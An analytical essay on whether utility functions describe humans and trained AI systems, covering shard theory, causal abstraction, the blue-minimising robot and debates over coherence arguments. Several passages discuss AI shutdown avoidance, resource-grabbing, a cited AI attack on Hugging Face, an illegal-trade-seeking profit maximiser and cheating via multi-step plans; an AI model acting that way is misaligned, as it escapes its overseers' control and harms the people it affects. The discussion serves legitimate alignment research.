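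Pope and Turner describe how planning could grow out of simpler habits. A baby has learned to grab any juice it sees. One day it happens to turn round, sees juice behind it and drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the baby gradually learns to turn whenever it believes there is juice behind it. By then it is also acquiring shards for other things, including friendly adults. If it kept turning back and forth between the adult and the juice, it would reach neither, so learning tends to remove this dithering. Pope and Turner picture the shards as bidding for plans, with the juice shard favouring those that end in juice.

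This story partly fills each of the gaps van Gelder identified. Rewards explain where values come from, new rewards change them, and the bidding gives a rough account of deliberation. LessWrong's reference page, *shard theory*, suggests that large neural networks could contain shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which might explain why people act against their better judgement. The theory also bears on forecasts of AI behaviour. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asks whether superhuman AI will pursue one goal ruthlessly or behave like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

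Ngo, although a sceptic about utilities himself, complains that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. He wants to know how simple rules combine into parts that pursue goals, and how rational agents emerge from those parts. In his view, shard theorists have been so determined to reject the expected utility maximiser that they have ignored this question. A friendlier critic similarly objects that shard theory starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and bargain with each other, without explaining how one becomes the other. On this critic's account, the theory explains an agent by the smaller agents inside it, which still need explaining themselves.

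Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, but argued that shards differ from a bag of shallow tricks because they interlock and build on one another, and pointed to later evidence of several context-dependent shards in a network trained to solve mazes. The missing middle still matters for choosing between abstractions. At the start of the story, a list of rules describes the agent better than a utility function does. By the end, each shard resembles a small agent with goals, and the obvious way to analyse bargaining between shards is to give each one a utility function. Until shard theorists can say when the change happens, their theory doesn't show which description to use for a particular system.

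### From "not how it works" to "don't use it"

Suppose the sceptics are right that people and trained machines don't calculate utilities. It doesn't follow that we should stop using utility functions to describe them. That conclusion also requires the following:

- The user's question depends on something that the utility function leaves out.
- Another model answers the question better, and the user knows enough to apply it.
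- The user can't make up for the omission by being less confident.
- The user wants to describe the agent, rather than decide how it ought to choose.

A defender can accept the sceptics' premise and reject any of these conclusions. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay that separates claims people often confuse, lists the hypothesis that the first AI with general intelligence will behave as if it were maximising some utility function. A second hypothesis is that AI will behave more and more like this as it improves well beyond human level. Both hypotheses are about behaviour, so finding no utilities inside such a system would not refute either of them, though it might be a reason to look harder for exceptions.

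Better models are also less common than the sceptics' examples suggest. Nobody can yet calculate a person's next choice from their shards, and Moscati argues that even the simple rules some psychologists prefer are too demanding for people to follow. The essay that prompted the remark about the centre of mass accepts that a utility function obscures the underlying machinery. But it calls a utility function more precise than the usual alternative, guessing what is good for others, and proposes adding uncertainty to account for what it leaves out.

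Adding uncertainty to a forecast makes it better calibrated but no more informative. In the week-off example, a cautious forecaster who hears that the sister disliked the coast, but can't tell which traveller copies her, might give each a 50% chance of still going there. That would be right on average but wouldn't predict either traveller's choice. Finding out who copies her would be worthwhile if it took only a question or two, but learning the equivalent about a brain or a large neural network may take years of research.

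Perplexed mainly defended utility functions as part of a theory of how people ought to choose, not as a way to forecast their choices, and was happy to leave human error to psychologists. Pjeby replied that our preferences often leave two options unranked, so anyone who turns those preferences into a single scale, for instance to build a machine that serves us, has to invent the missing comparisons. Another commenter thought little would be lost, because human thinking is a mess that we shouldn't copy into machines. But some gaps in a person's preferences are not mistakes. A patient who hasn't decided between a longer life and a less painful one may want time to think, and a machine that had already filled in the answer would have no reason to wait.

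## The view that a mapping to the mechanism justifies the tool

Worley shares the sceptics' doubts about utility functions but still uses them, provided that some mapping connects the utility function to a description closer to the agent's mechanism. Worley compares this to functional programming, where programmers rely on such a mapping every day. It works well there, although it doesn't preserve everything a programmer might want to know.

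### Programs that describe values

Most computers follow a design that John von Neumann, co-author of the utility theorem, helped develop in the 1940s. A processor does the arithmetic, a memory stores numbers, and a connection between them carries one number at a time. Programmers using a conventional language write commands that change the memory step by step. In a functional language, they write an expression for the result, and a program called a compiler translates it into steps for the machine.

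Backus, in his *1977 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, published in 1978, compared a conventional program with a functional one on the small task of multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the products. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 6, 5, 4, the answer is 6 + 10 + 12 = 28. The conventional program sets a memory cell to 0 and adds one product at a time, so the cell contains 0, then 6, then 16, then 28. To understand this program, a reader has to run it mentally. The functional program amounts to "pair up the lists, multiply each pair, add the results". It doesn't refer to memory cells, and it works for any two lists of equal length.

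Backus liked functional programs because they obey general laws, so people can prove things about large classes of them. Theorists like utility functions for much the same reason. He admitted that functional programs ran inefficiently on von Neumann's design, but he blamed this on his profession's dependence on that design and hoped for new kinds of computer. A forecaster can't redesign an agent to suit a utility function the way engineers can redesign a computer to suit a language. *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a memo from Stanford's AI laboratory, also doubted that functional programming by itself would fix the slow traffic between processor and memory. It proposed doing many operations at once, which functional and conventional programming both allow.

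### What a compiler preserves

Suppose a functional program defines its output as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. The value is 1,000,000 × 1,000,001 ÷ 2 = 500,000,500,000, and the program will print that number under any correct compiler if it finishes. We can also predict, without looking at the machine's steps, that it will print 499,999,500,000 if the programmer lowers the limit to 999,999.

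Some functional languages are "lazy", meaning the machine puts off each calculation until something needs the result. A lazy program that sums a list of a million numbers may store "0 + 1", then "(0 + 1) + 2", and so on, without adding anything. By the end, the million suspended additions fill 32 megabytes of memory if each takes 32 bytes. A better compiler detects that the program will need the total anyway and has the machine do each addition at once, which takes only a few memory cells.

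On a machine with 10 megabytes of free memory, the lazy version crashes and the other version prints the answer. The expression has the same value in both, so nobody could predict the crash from that value. The mapping preserves the answer but not the memory used, so a programmer who worries about crashes has to know something about the compiler.

The comparison makes utility functions look better justified than they are in one respect, because compiler writers start from the expression and make the machine conform to it. Someone who models a person or a trained AI system has to start from a mechanism that nobody built around a utility function, and there may be no good translation between the two.

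### Two routes to one prediction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed causal model and a simpler one agree about the same system. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use the example of a gas, which has about 10²² particles per litre. To predict how heating will change its temperature and pressure, we could work out how every particle will move and calculate both quantities from that. Or we could treat the heating as a change in temperature and use the gas laws. If the simpler model is adequate, both methods give the same prediction.

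The same condition makes sense for agents. It requires two translations. One, usually written τ, turns a state of the mechanism into a state of the utility model, and the other, ω, turns an intervention on the mechanism into an intervention on the utility model. The mapping is adequate if, for every intervention i in a stated set,

τ(the mechanism's state after i) = the utility model's state after ω(i).

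Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the models must also agree about an agent that nobody disturbs.

In the week-off example, one traveller copies his sister. Her bad week at the coast translates into a fall in his u(coast) from 1 to, say, 0.5, and both routes then lead to a week in the city. For the other traveller, the same event translates into no change, so the two men need different translations of interventions even though they share a utility function.

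Sometimes no mapping to the mechanism will work. Rubenstein and colleagues describe how researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results. They accept the view that one part of the total (LDL) raises the risk while the other (HDL) lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the risk. A model that contains only the total makes the same prediction for both diets, so it must be wrong about at least one. A utility function fails in the same way if two events change the utilities identically but lead the agent to behave differently.

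Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a model of someone's beliefs and desires is faithful to a model of their neurons. They find the 2017 definition too permissive, partly because a convenient choice of ω, the translation of interventions, can hide real differences between the models. In their stricter version, the translation of states determines ω.

In one example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run two advertisements. A simple model of the election contains only each group's total vote and the winner. Running an advertisement is easy to represent in this model. Forcing one particular voter to vote yes has no equivalent in it, because the total for that voter's group could still be anything from 1 to 33. The model is therefore adequate for working out the effects of advertising, but not of bribing individual voters.

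The claim that a mapping holds is therefore incomplete until someone states the interventions. One test in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a method for testing explanations of neural networks, runs a network on one input while swapping in some of the values the network computed for another. The paper treats a 10% chance of swapping each value and a 50% chance as tests of two different claims, because swapping at 50% disturbs the network much more severely.

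### Measuring the error

Few simple models agree perfectly with detailed ones. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure the disagreement as the largest gap between the two models' predictions across all allowed interventions and circumstances.

Suppose an agent buys insurance by a rule of thumb. It pays up to 1.2 times the expected loss, whatever its wealth. An observer who has seen it only at a wealth of 100, facing a 25% chance of losing 64, might reasonably credit it with the square-root utility function from the earlier insurance example. The two models predict the following maximum payments:

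| Wealth | Chance of losing 64 | Utility model | Rule of thumb | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 19 | 19.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.84 | 7.68 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50% | 36 | 38.4 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 25% | 16.52 | 19.2 | 2.68 |
| 64 | 25% | 28 | 19.2 | 8.8 |

The error over these cases is 2.4 if interventions can change only the risk, and 8.8 if they can also change the agent's wealth.

A smaller gap can matter more than a larger one. If an insurer charges 18 for cover against the 25% risk, both models predict that the agent with 64 will buy, despite the gap of 8.8. The gap of 2.68 is more harmful, because the utility model predicts that the agent with 400 will refuse when in fact it will buy. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the user choose the measure of distance. They also offer versions that average over circumstances or count only serious errors.

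Judging a mapping by its worst intervention can also be too harsh. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody heats a room that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore let users weight the detailed interventions by how likely they are. Researchers who study neural networks often use a simpler score, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as the proportion of matched interventions that have equivalent effects in both models.

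Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ran a test of this kind on utility functions. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much pollution to allow, and asked whether each country could be modelled as one agent with its own utility function. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into changes in the countries' utility functions. They then compared the resulting predictions with a forecast that ignored the changes:

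| Voting rule | Error of the utility model | Error when ignoring the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the third rule, a forecaster would have done better to assume that nothing had happened. The simulation is a fairly easy test for utility functions, because the simulated citizens maximise utility themselves, but it shows that a utility function can fail.

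### When the translation does the work

Agreement under intervention is weak evidence if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any neural network to any algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They took language models with random weights and found translations under which the models matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of the tests. The models had learned nothing, so the match came from the translations. Similarly, a compiler could do the machine's work for it by calculating 500,000,500,000 itself and having the machine print it.

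The obvious remedy is to restrict the translation before testing it. Most researchers allow only linear translations, in which each quantity in the simple model corresponds roughly to a weighted sum of activity in the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that networks may not store all their information linearly, and that without the restriction there is no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy. They also found that as training went on, simpler translations were enough to produce a perfect match. We may therefore learn something from the translation's complexity that we can't learn from the score.

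*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree under every corresponding intervention and still leave open which parts of the mechanism represent which quantity. To settle that, researchers use a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each quantity in the simple model has its own separate set of parts in the mechanism. A mentalist who wants to find utilities in the orbitofrontal cortex needs something like this, but someone who only wants to forecast behavior does not.

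### Levels and patterns

Philosophers and cognitive scientists defended simplified descriptions long before anyone formalised causal abstraction. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. For example, one program could find the sum from 1 to 1,000,000 with about a million additions, while another could use the formula above, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. The two programs are the same at Marr's top level but differ at the second because they use different algorithms.

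A utility function belongs at Marr's top level, which he thought indispensable. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying the flight of birds through feathers alone. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) aim to describe neural networks at the middle level, and warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to a network's inner workings. Marr's levels clarify what kind of description a utility function is. A cash register has a tidy description at the top level because its designers wanted a machine that adds, but the levels don't guarantee that a given agent has one.

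The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail, even if the description contains some errors. He thought beliefs and desires were real in this sense. One of his examples was the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to simple rules. A small shape called a glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 100 squares further on after 400 steps, without applying the rules to each square.

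That prediction fails if another shape lies in the glider's path. An observer then has to use the rules for squares again, or learn what happens when gliders hit other shapes. Dennett gives a good reason to take a utility function seriously when it compresses an agent's behaviour, but a pattern in past behaviour may not hold after the next disturbance. The two-route test is better suited to checking whether it will.

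### The blue-minimising robot

In 2011 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera round, and fires at any part of the picture where the blue reading passes a threshold. People watching it would naturally conclude that it wants there to be fewer blue things. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes what happens when someone changes its surroundings:

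| Change | An agent that wants less blue | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds blue objects | Shoots them | Shoots them |
| A grey projector displays a blue hologram | Shoots the projector | Shoots the hologram on every visit |
| Someone fits a colour-inverting lens to the camera | Removes the lens or allows for it | Shoots yellow objects and ignores blue ones |

The "wants less blue" model mispredicts the program when an object is blue but doesn't look blue to the camera, or looks blue but isn't. The model is right 90% of the time if nine tests in ten use ordinary blue objects and the tenth uses a hologram, but only 10% of the time if those proportions are reversed.

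A robot that wants less blue might shoot at the hologram because it mistakes it for a solid object, but this could explain only the first shot. Alexander imagines giving the robot a human-level intelligence in a side module and teaching it how projectors work, and the robot still fires at the hologram because the program that controls the laser hasn't changed. We could amend the goal to cover holograms and lenses, but Alexander considers this overfitting and calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A wish to *see* less blue doesn't explain the behavior either. As one commenter noted, a robot that wanted this could alter its own camera, and nothing in the program would lead it to do that.

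Another commenter, Wei Dai, proposed a robot that does maximise a utility function. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour if shot, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It behaves exactly like Alexander's robot in all three situations, so these changes in surroundings can't distinguish the two robots.

An engineer could distinguish Dai's robot from Alexander's by changing their insides. If she edits Dai's robot so that it expects its shots to have no effect, it no longer has a reason to fire. Alexander's robot contains no such expectation to edit. But if she raises the threshold for blue, both robots will spare pale blue objects, and we can describe this as a change in which colours they dislike. A utility model of Alexander's robot can therefore be adequate for someone who adjusts thresholds and badly wrong for someone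 who tries to change what it expects.

### When the policy changes

Robert Lucas raised the same problem in economics in 1976. He argued that economists couldn't safely use relationships in past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. People have long expected inflation of 2%. Economists observe that unemployment is 5% in years when inflation is 2%, and 4% in years when it is 4%, and draw a line through the data. If the government holds inflation at 6%, the line implies unemployment of 3%. But people soon come to expect 6%, and unemployment goes back to 5%. The line fitted every past year because people expected 2% inflation, and it fails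 once the policy changes that expectation.

Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that stay the same when policy changes, above all people's preferences and the available technology. His argument therefore treats utility functions as part of the mechanism, and they are supposed to stay fixed when surface regularities break down. This is a serious point in their favour, since a utility function can remain accurate after changes that make a line fitted to past data unreliable.

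The same reasoning applies to utility functions. Whether one is deep enough to stay fixed depends on the intervention. A tax on cigarettes may leave smokers' preferences unchanged, but a ten-year campaign that makes smoking embarrassing probably won't. An economist who treats preferences as fixed during such a campaign repeats the mistake of the economists who trusted the line.

### Four grades of mapping

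Worley asked only that there be a mapping, which could mean several things. The robot and the model "wants less blue" illustrate four grades:

| Grade | What the user has | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An assurance that some translation from circuits to goals exists | Nothing about new cases |
| 2 | A goal fitted to a week of the robot's shots | Forecasts while nothing changes |
| 3 | Checks that the goal still fits when people add, remove or repaint solid objects | Forecasts about those changes |
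| 4 | Also, the knowledge that the camera's blue reading triggers the laser | Warnings about holograms and lenses |

Taken literally, Worley's condition is met at grade 1, but the result about untrained networks shows that grade 1 is worth little. As-if modelling usually stops at grade 2, which may be enough for an insurer whose customers and policies stay the same. Anyone who plans to change something needs grade 3 for that change, but the economists who drew a line through the inflation data had only grade 2.

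Grade 4 is worth the extra effort when mistakes are expensive or when nobody can list the changes in advance. It doesn't require complete knowledge of the mechanism. A user who knows that the camera's reading triggers the laser can foresee trouble with coloured lights, dirty lenses and blue reflections without knowing anything else about the robot's electronics. Researchers are also developing tools to find such weak points in models of AI systems. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for instance, presents a method for diagnosing and improving proposed abstractions of language models.

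### Whether the mapping makes the utility function redundant

One could object that a user with a good mapping no longer needs the utility function. To have the mapping, the user must understand the mechanism, and someone who understands the mechanism can predict the agent directly.

The objection holds for Alexander's robot. Its program takes two sentences to describe, and a utility function that matched it everywhere would be longer and less clear. But mechanisms are rarely that simple. Nobody predicts the pressure in a tyre by following every particle, even though physicists know how particles and pressure are related. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the detailed model may take too long to run, or may be a black box that nobody can use to simulate a new intervention.

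A researcher can also check a mapping without being able to run the mechanism, by intervening on the real agent in a sample of ways and seeing whether the utility model, adjusted to match each intervention, predicts what the agent does. Other people can then rely on the result, as programmers rely on compilers whose code they have never read. They take a risk if their own interventions fall outside the sample, so the mapping has to come with the stated set of interventions.

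Sometimes the simpler description is the better explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more detailed than "because the target was red", but it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, if a traveller would have gone to the coast under many slightly different brain states, we may learn more about what would have changed her mind from "she liked it best" than from a full account of her actual brain state.

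The objection is weakest against general theorems such as Tarsney's, which aren't about any one mechanism. A mapping becomes necessary only when someone applies such a theorem to a particular system. Before concluding that a given AI model will probably try to avoid being switched off, they need evidence that a utility function describes what that model does when someone tries to switch it off.

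## Whether "maximises a utility function" rules anything out

Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that saying an advanced AI will maximise a utility function rules nothing out, because, as pjeby had argued earlier, every possible agent fits some utility function. People often present the claim as a forecast, but a forecast has to rule something out. Several people have since tried to make the claim do so by adding a condition to it.

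### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose a robot can move its arm left (L) or right (R) at each of three steps. A history is the whole sequence of what happens, as opposed to the state of the world at one moment, and this robot has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. Its policy is to twitch left, right, left. We give that history a utility of 1 and every other history 0:

| History | Utility |
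|---|---|
| LLL | 0 |
| LLR | 0 |
| LRL | 1 |
| LRR | 0 |
| RLL | 0 |
| RLR | 0 |
| RRL | 0 |
| RRR | 0 |

The robot gets 1, the most it could have got, so it maximises this function. We could write a similar function for a robot that followed any of the other seven histories.

We already had to know that the robot would twitch left, right, left to fill in the table. Picking one history out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers, and so does writing down the policy. The table doesn't help us predict a fourth movement. It also doesn't help if somebody forces the arm left at step 2, because every history still possible then has a utility of 0.

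Shah's own version handles interruptions. It awards 1 at every step where the agent does what its policy specifies, given everything that has happened so far. A commenter who had co-written a paper with the same construction pointed out that it can fail when the agent can switch itself off. If a robot's policy is to switch itself off at step 1, it scores a total of 1 by obeying, but it would score 2 by disobeying at step 1 and obeying at steps 2 and 3. To prevent this, the function must award nothing after the first act of disobedience. Shah had assumed an agent that runs forever, for which this problem doesn't arise.

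Shah argues that we can't infer that an agent has goals from the fact that it maximises a utility function. He gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Each maximises some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them, but none of them seems to be trying to achieve anything. They could even be intelligent, if part of the machine predicted the future accurately but had no effect on what the machine did. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from a theorem about utility.

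The inference matters because people use it to argue that AI is dangerous. One common warning is that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. If the function assigns each history a 0 or a 1, a slight error could be assigning a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The warning is much more plausible when the function is wrong about something like whether people care that their experiences are real. Shah thinks the warning is really about slightly wrong goals, and that it needs a separate reason to expect an AI to have goals.

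### States and histories

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so whoever uses it has to decide what the outcomes are. If they are states of the world at one moment, the theorem excludes a lot of behaviour, but it also excludes much of what people care about, such as winning a race honestly rather than taking a short cut to the same medal, or never being the first to cheat in a repeated game. If the outcomes are whole histories, a utility function can include all of this, but an agent that only twitches also maximises some utility function. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) found that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used to clarify it.

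There are options in between. In the discussion of Tyre's essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski suggested that utility could be a weighted sum of local values, as if someone slid a small window along the history and scored each view. The width of the window then determines how much the theory excludes. For the robot with three movements, we can count the histories that some utility function of this kind makes the single best one:

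| Movements in the window | Histories that can be the single best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (LLL and RRR) |
| 2 | 6 (all except LRL and RLR) |
| 3 | 8 |

If the window covers one movement, order makes no difference, so LRL always ties with LLR and RLL. If it covers two, LRL always ties with RLR, because each contains one LR and one RL. A window of three covers the whole history, as in Shah's construction. A robot that reliably twitches left, right, left is therefore a counterexample to the claim "it has a favourite history" when the window is one or two movements wide, but no robot is a counterexample when it is three wide. Outside toy examples, nobody has a principled way to set the width, though it must at least be wide enough to include both the making and the keeping of a promise.

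### Describing options finely

Philosophers had met the same problem in a different form. John Broome imagined a man, Maurice, who prefers Rome to the Alps because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But Maurice prefers the Alps to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone climbing. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if "home, having turned down the Alps" and "home, having turned down Rome" are different options.

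In a 1996 paper on decision theory as a theory of practical rationality, James Dreier called this move fine individuation and worried that it makes the axioms trivial. If each of Maurice's three options comes in two versions, depending on what he turned down, there are six options. Maurice can face only three pairs of them, and no option belongs to more than one pair, so his choices can't form a circle. He may still prefer one version of staying at home to the other, but nobody can offer him that choice, so his choices can't reveal the preference. Even if we ignore what he turned down, home on Monday and home on Tuesday are different options under a fine enough description.

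Dreier proposed asking people whether they were drawing the distinction. If Maurice says that staying at home is the same to him whatever the alternative was, his preferences are inconsistent after all. This seems reasonable for Maurice, but it relies on what he says as well as what he chooses. It also doesn't work for an agent that can't answer, or one whose answers we have no reason to trust.

Shah's histories are the finest possible individuation of outcomes, since a history includes everything the agent ever turned down. The agent that paid three cents to get its own apple back could have preferred the history that included the three trades.

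### What the agent would have done

One commenter objected that Shah's construction works less well when we know what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise, and that in practice people can often find this out. Suppose an engineer can restrict the robot to any two of its eight histories and see which it picks. There are 28 pairs, so 2²⁸ (about 268 million) patterns of choices are possible. Only 8! = 40,320 of these are consistent with a ranking of the histories. If the robot is never indifferent, the claim that it maximises a utility function now rules out all but about one pattern in 6,700.

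Shah agreed that the claim has content in cases like the commenter's example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. He accepted that for a particular system it will often be obvious which resources are limited and what a coherent agent would do with them. But he was attacking a more abstract argument, which starts only from the fact that some future AI is intelligent. We can't learn from that fact what the AI would do in situations that never arise.

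The engineer's test also works only if the histories leave out which alternative the engineer offered. If "LRL, when the alternative was RRR" and "LRL, when the alternative was LLL" are different outcomes, all 268 million patterns fit some utility function again. Knowing more about an agent's behaviour therefore helps only if we have already agreed that the same outcome can appear in more than one choice.

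### Simpler than the policy

Demski conceded that utility theory doesn't strictly rule out any policy, but argued that we can still learn something from it if we expect simplicity. Expecting an agent to have simple goals and beliefs leads to different predictions from expecting it to have a simple policy. Suppose a commuter has always walked to the station along the High Street, and one morning the street is closed. We can't predict what she will do from her simplest policy, "walk along the High Street". But if we assume she wants to catch her train and knows the town, we can predict that she will take a side street.

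Demski thinks goals and beliefs are the better guide to what people do in unusual situations when they have time to think. The corresponding claim about AI, which could turn out to be false, is that the behaviour of highly capable agents will fit a simple utility function. Demski didn't think the usual coherence arguments supported this claim, and wasn't sure whether anyone could adapt them to support it.

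Ngo replied that people already explain each other by simple goals and beliefs without using utility theory, and that utility theory makes some ordinary goals look very complicated. For example, refusing to lie is a simple rule, but a utility function that penalises each lie doesn't capture it, because an agent with that function would tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow. Demski agreed that a simple policy is often the better description of rule-followers, but pointed out that nobody had made the everyday theory of goals precise enough to compete with utility theory. Ngo compared utility theory to behaviourism in psychology, which was more formal than everyday talk about minds and, in his view, less correct. Ngo's objection is a reason not to require that every goal be written as a utility function. It doesn't refute Demski's main point, because a limit on complexity would make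 claims about goals rule something out, whatever form the goals take.

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system is an optimiser if it is more efficient to predict it as an expected utility maximiser than as a mechanism. "More efficient" can mean that the prediction takes less time and effort. Most of us would predict a chess program by asking what we would do to win, because working through its code on paper would take far too long. It can also mean that the shortest program that predicts the system does so by treating it as a maximiser. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world and select whatever leads to the robot's actual twitches, but it would be longer and no more accurate. Fernandez compares explaining the robot by such a utility function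 to explaining a mishap by saying that a witch did it.

Which description is shorter can depend on how much behaviour we want to cover. Suppose a mouse in a maze of 1,000 squares always takes a shortest route to the cheese. A table that lists one of four directions for every square takes 2,000 bits. A program that reads a map and finds the shortest route might take 8,000. The table is shorter for one maze, but ten mazes need ten tables and 20,000 bits, while the program stays the same length. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, though as Fernandez notes, changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a mouse in a thousand mazes, but it could decide which description is shorter for a robot with three movements.

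Shah replied that for many people without technical knowledge, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a problem for the version of the test based on time and effort, which depends on who is doing the predicting, but not for the version based on program length. Another commenter objected to both versions because, to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, someone has to work out how it will behave and compare this with what various maximisers would do. By then, they could probably just check whether it will deceive people.

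### Starting from goals

When LessWrong's users reviewed the site's best posts of 2018, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed what Yudkowsky had meant. Kosoy read coherence arguments as starting from an agent that already has goals, and showing that expected utility maximisation is the right mathematics for it. Kosoy conceded that this doesn't achieve much, because the mathematics is still empty without further limits on the utility function. Kosoy concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions than those of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and keep studying goal-directed agents.

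Shah answered that he had missed Yudkowsky's point deliberately. He didn't deny that people would probably build AI systems with goals, but he wanted people to admit that this belief rested on intuition and not on a theorem. He asked readers to imagine an AI that can predict exactly what will happen. It never faces a lottery, so most of the axioms don't matter, and the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences. Such an AI would hardly be safer than one that had to guess, but Shah doubted that anyone could derive a catastrophe from transitivity alone.

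Theorems about dangerous behaviour assume more than that an agent maximises a utility function. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about. One condition is that the agent can use extra resources to reach a higher utility. The twitching robot can't, because it already has the highest utility possible. But a robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible might fight for batteries and spare parts.

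### Whether training removes odd preferences

In 2026 a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, returned to Shah's post and argued that the objection left out how coherence works in practice. Most training scores an agent on later results, so it penalises strategies that go round in circles. Suppose a system gets 10 points for coming home with an apple and loses a point for each trade. It scores 10 if it keeps the apple it started with, but only 7 if it first makes three trades that bring it back to the same apple. Training would soon remove a preference for histories with circular trades. Natural selection has done much the same to animals, which mostly behave as though they rank what they want.

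The comment cites the recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case where AI systems weren't sidetracked by arbitrary preferences about histories. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticises a related explanation of the attack, the idea Tarsney examined that power is useful for almost any goal. Arepo thinks this idea may be too vague to have predicted anything meaningful. One successful attack is also weak evidence about preferences, because a system could carry it out either by pursuing an outcome or by following habits that had worked in training.

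Another commenter replied that the argument from training is valid but adds a premise to the argument from coherence. Getting from coherence to danger requires a reason to think that outcomes are what matters to an AI, as well as an account of what follows if they are. Training on results can supply that reason. The commenter strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says that nobody has proved they must, and that this leaves an important opening for people trying to make AI safe.

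The reply seems right. Training on results removes only the preferences that lower the score, so a system that always sets off on its left foot could keep doing so. Developers can also score how a system acts, which would encourage preferences about histories. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives the example of a trading program that maximises only profit. It would make legal trades worth $5 million on Monday and $4 million on Wednesday, and an illegal one worth $8 million on Tuesday. A second program gets a utility of 1 if it copies the first program's legal trades and does nothing whenever the first would break the law. The second program makes $9 million rather than $17 million, but it maximises its utility function just as well as the first.

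The essay concludes that people should argue directly about which kind of agent is easier to train, which kind companies will want to use, and whether limits on conduct will survive once AI systems help design their successors. Training an agent to obey the law is harder than training it to make a profit, because a trader knows each day's profit at once, while courts take much longer to rule. A developer could train the profit-seeking program first and then train a second one to copy it within limits, which would very roughly double the cost. But this wouldn't help if the first program were too dangerous to build. The essay also mentions MONA, a method meant to stop agents from cheating through multi-step plans. It rewards an agent for its current step and for an overseer's opinion of that step, but not for what happens later.

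### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to measure how much a utility function helps explain behaviour, instead of asking whether one fits. In "Agents and Devices" (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for how an object moves. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent does whatever best achieves some goal. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each explanation is, given the object's behaviour.

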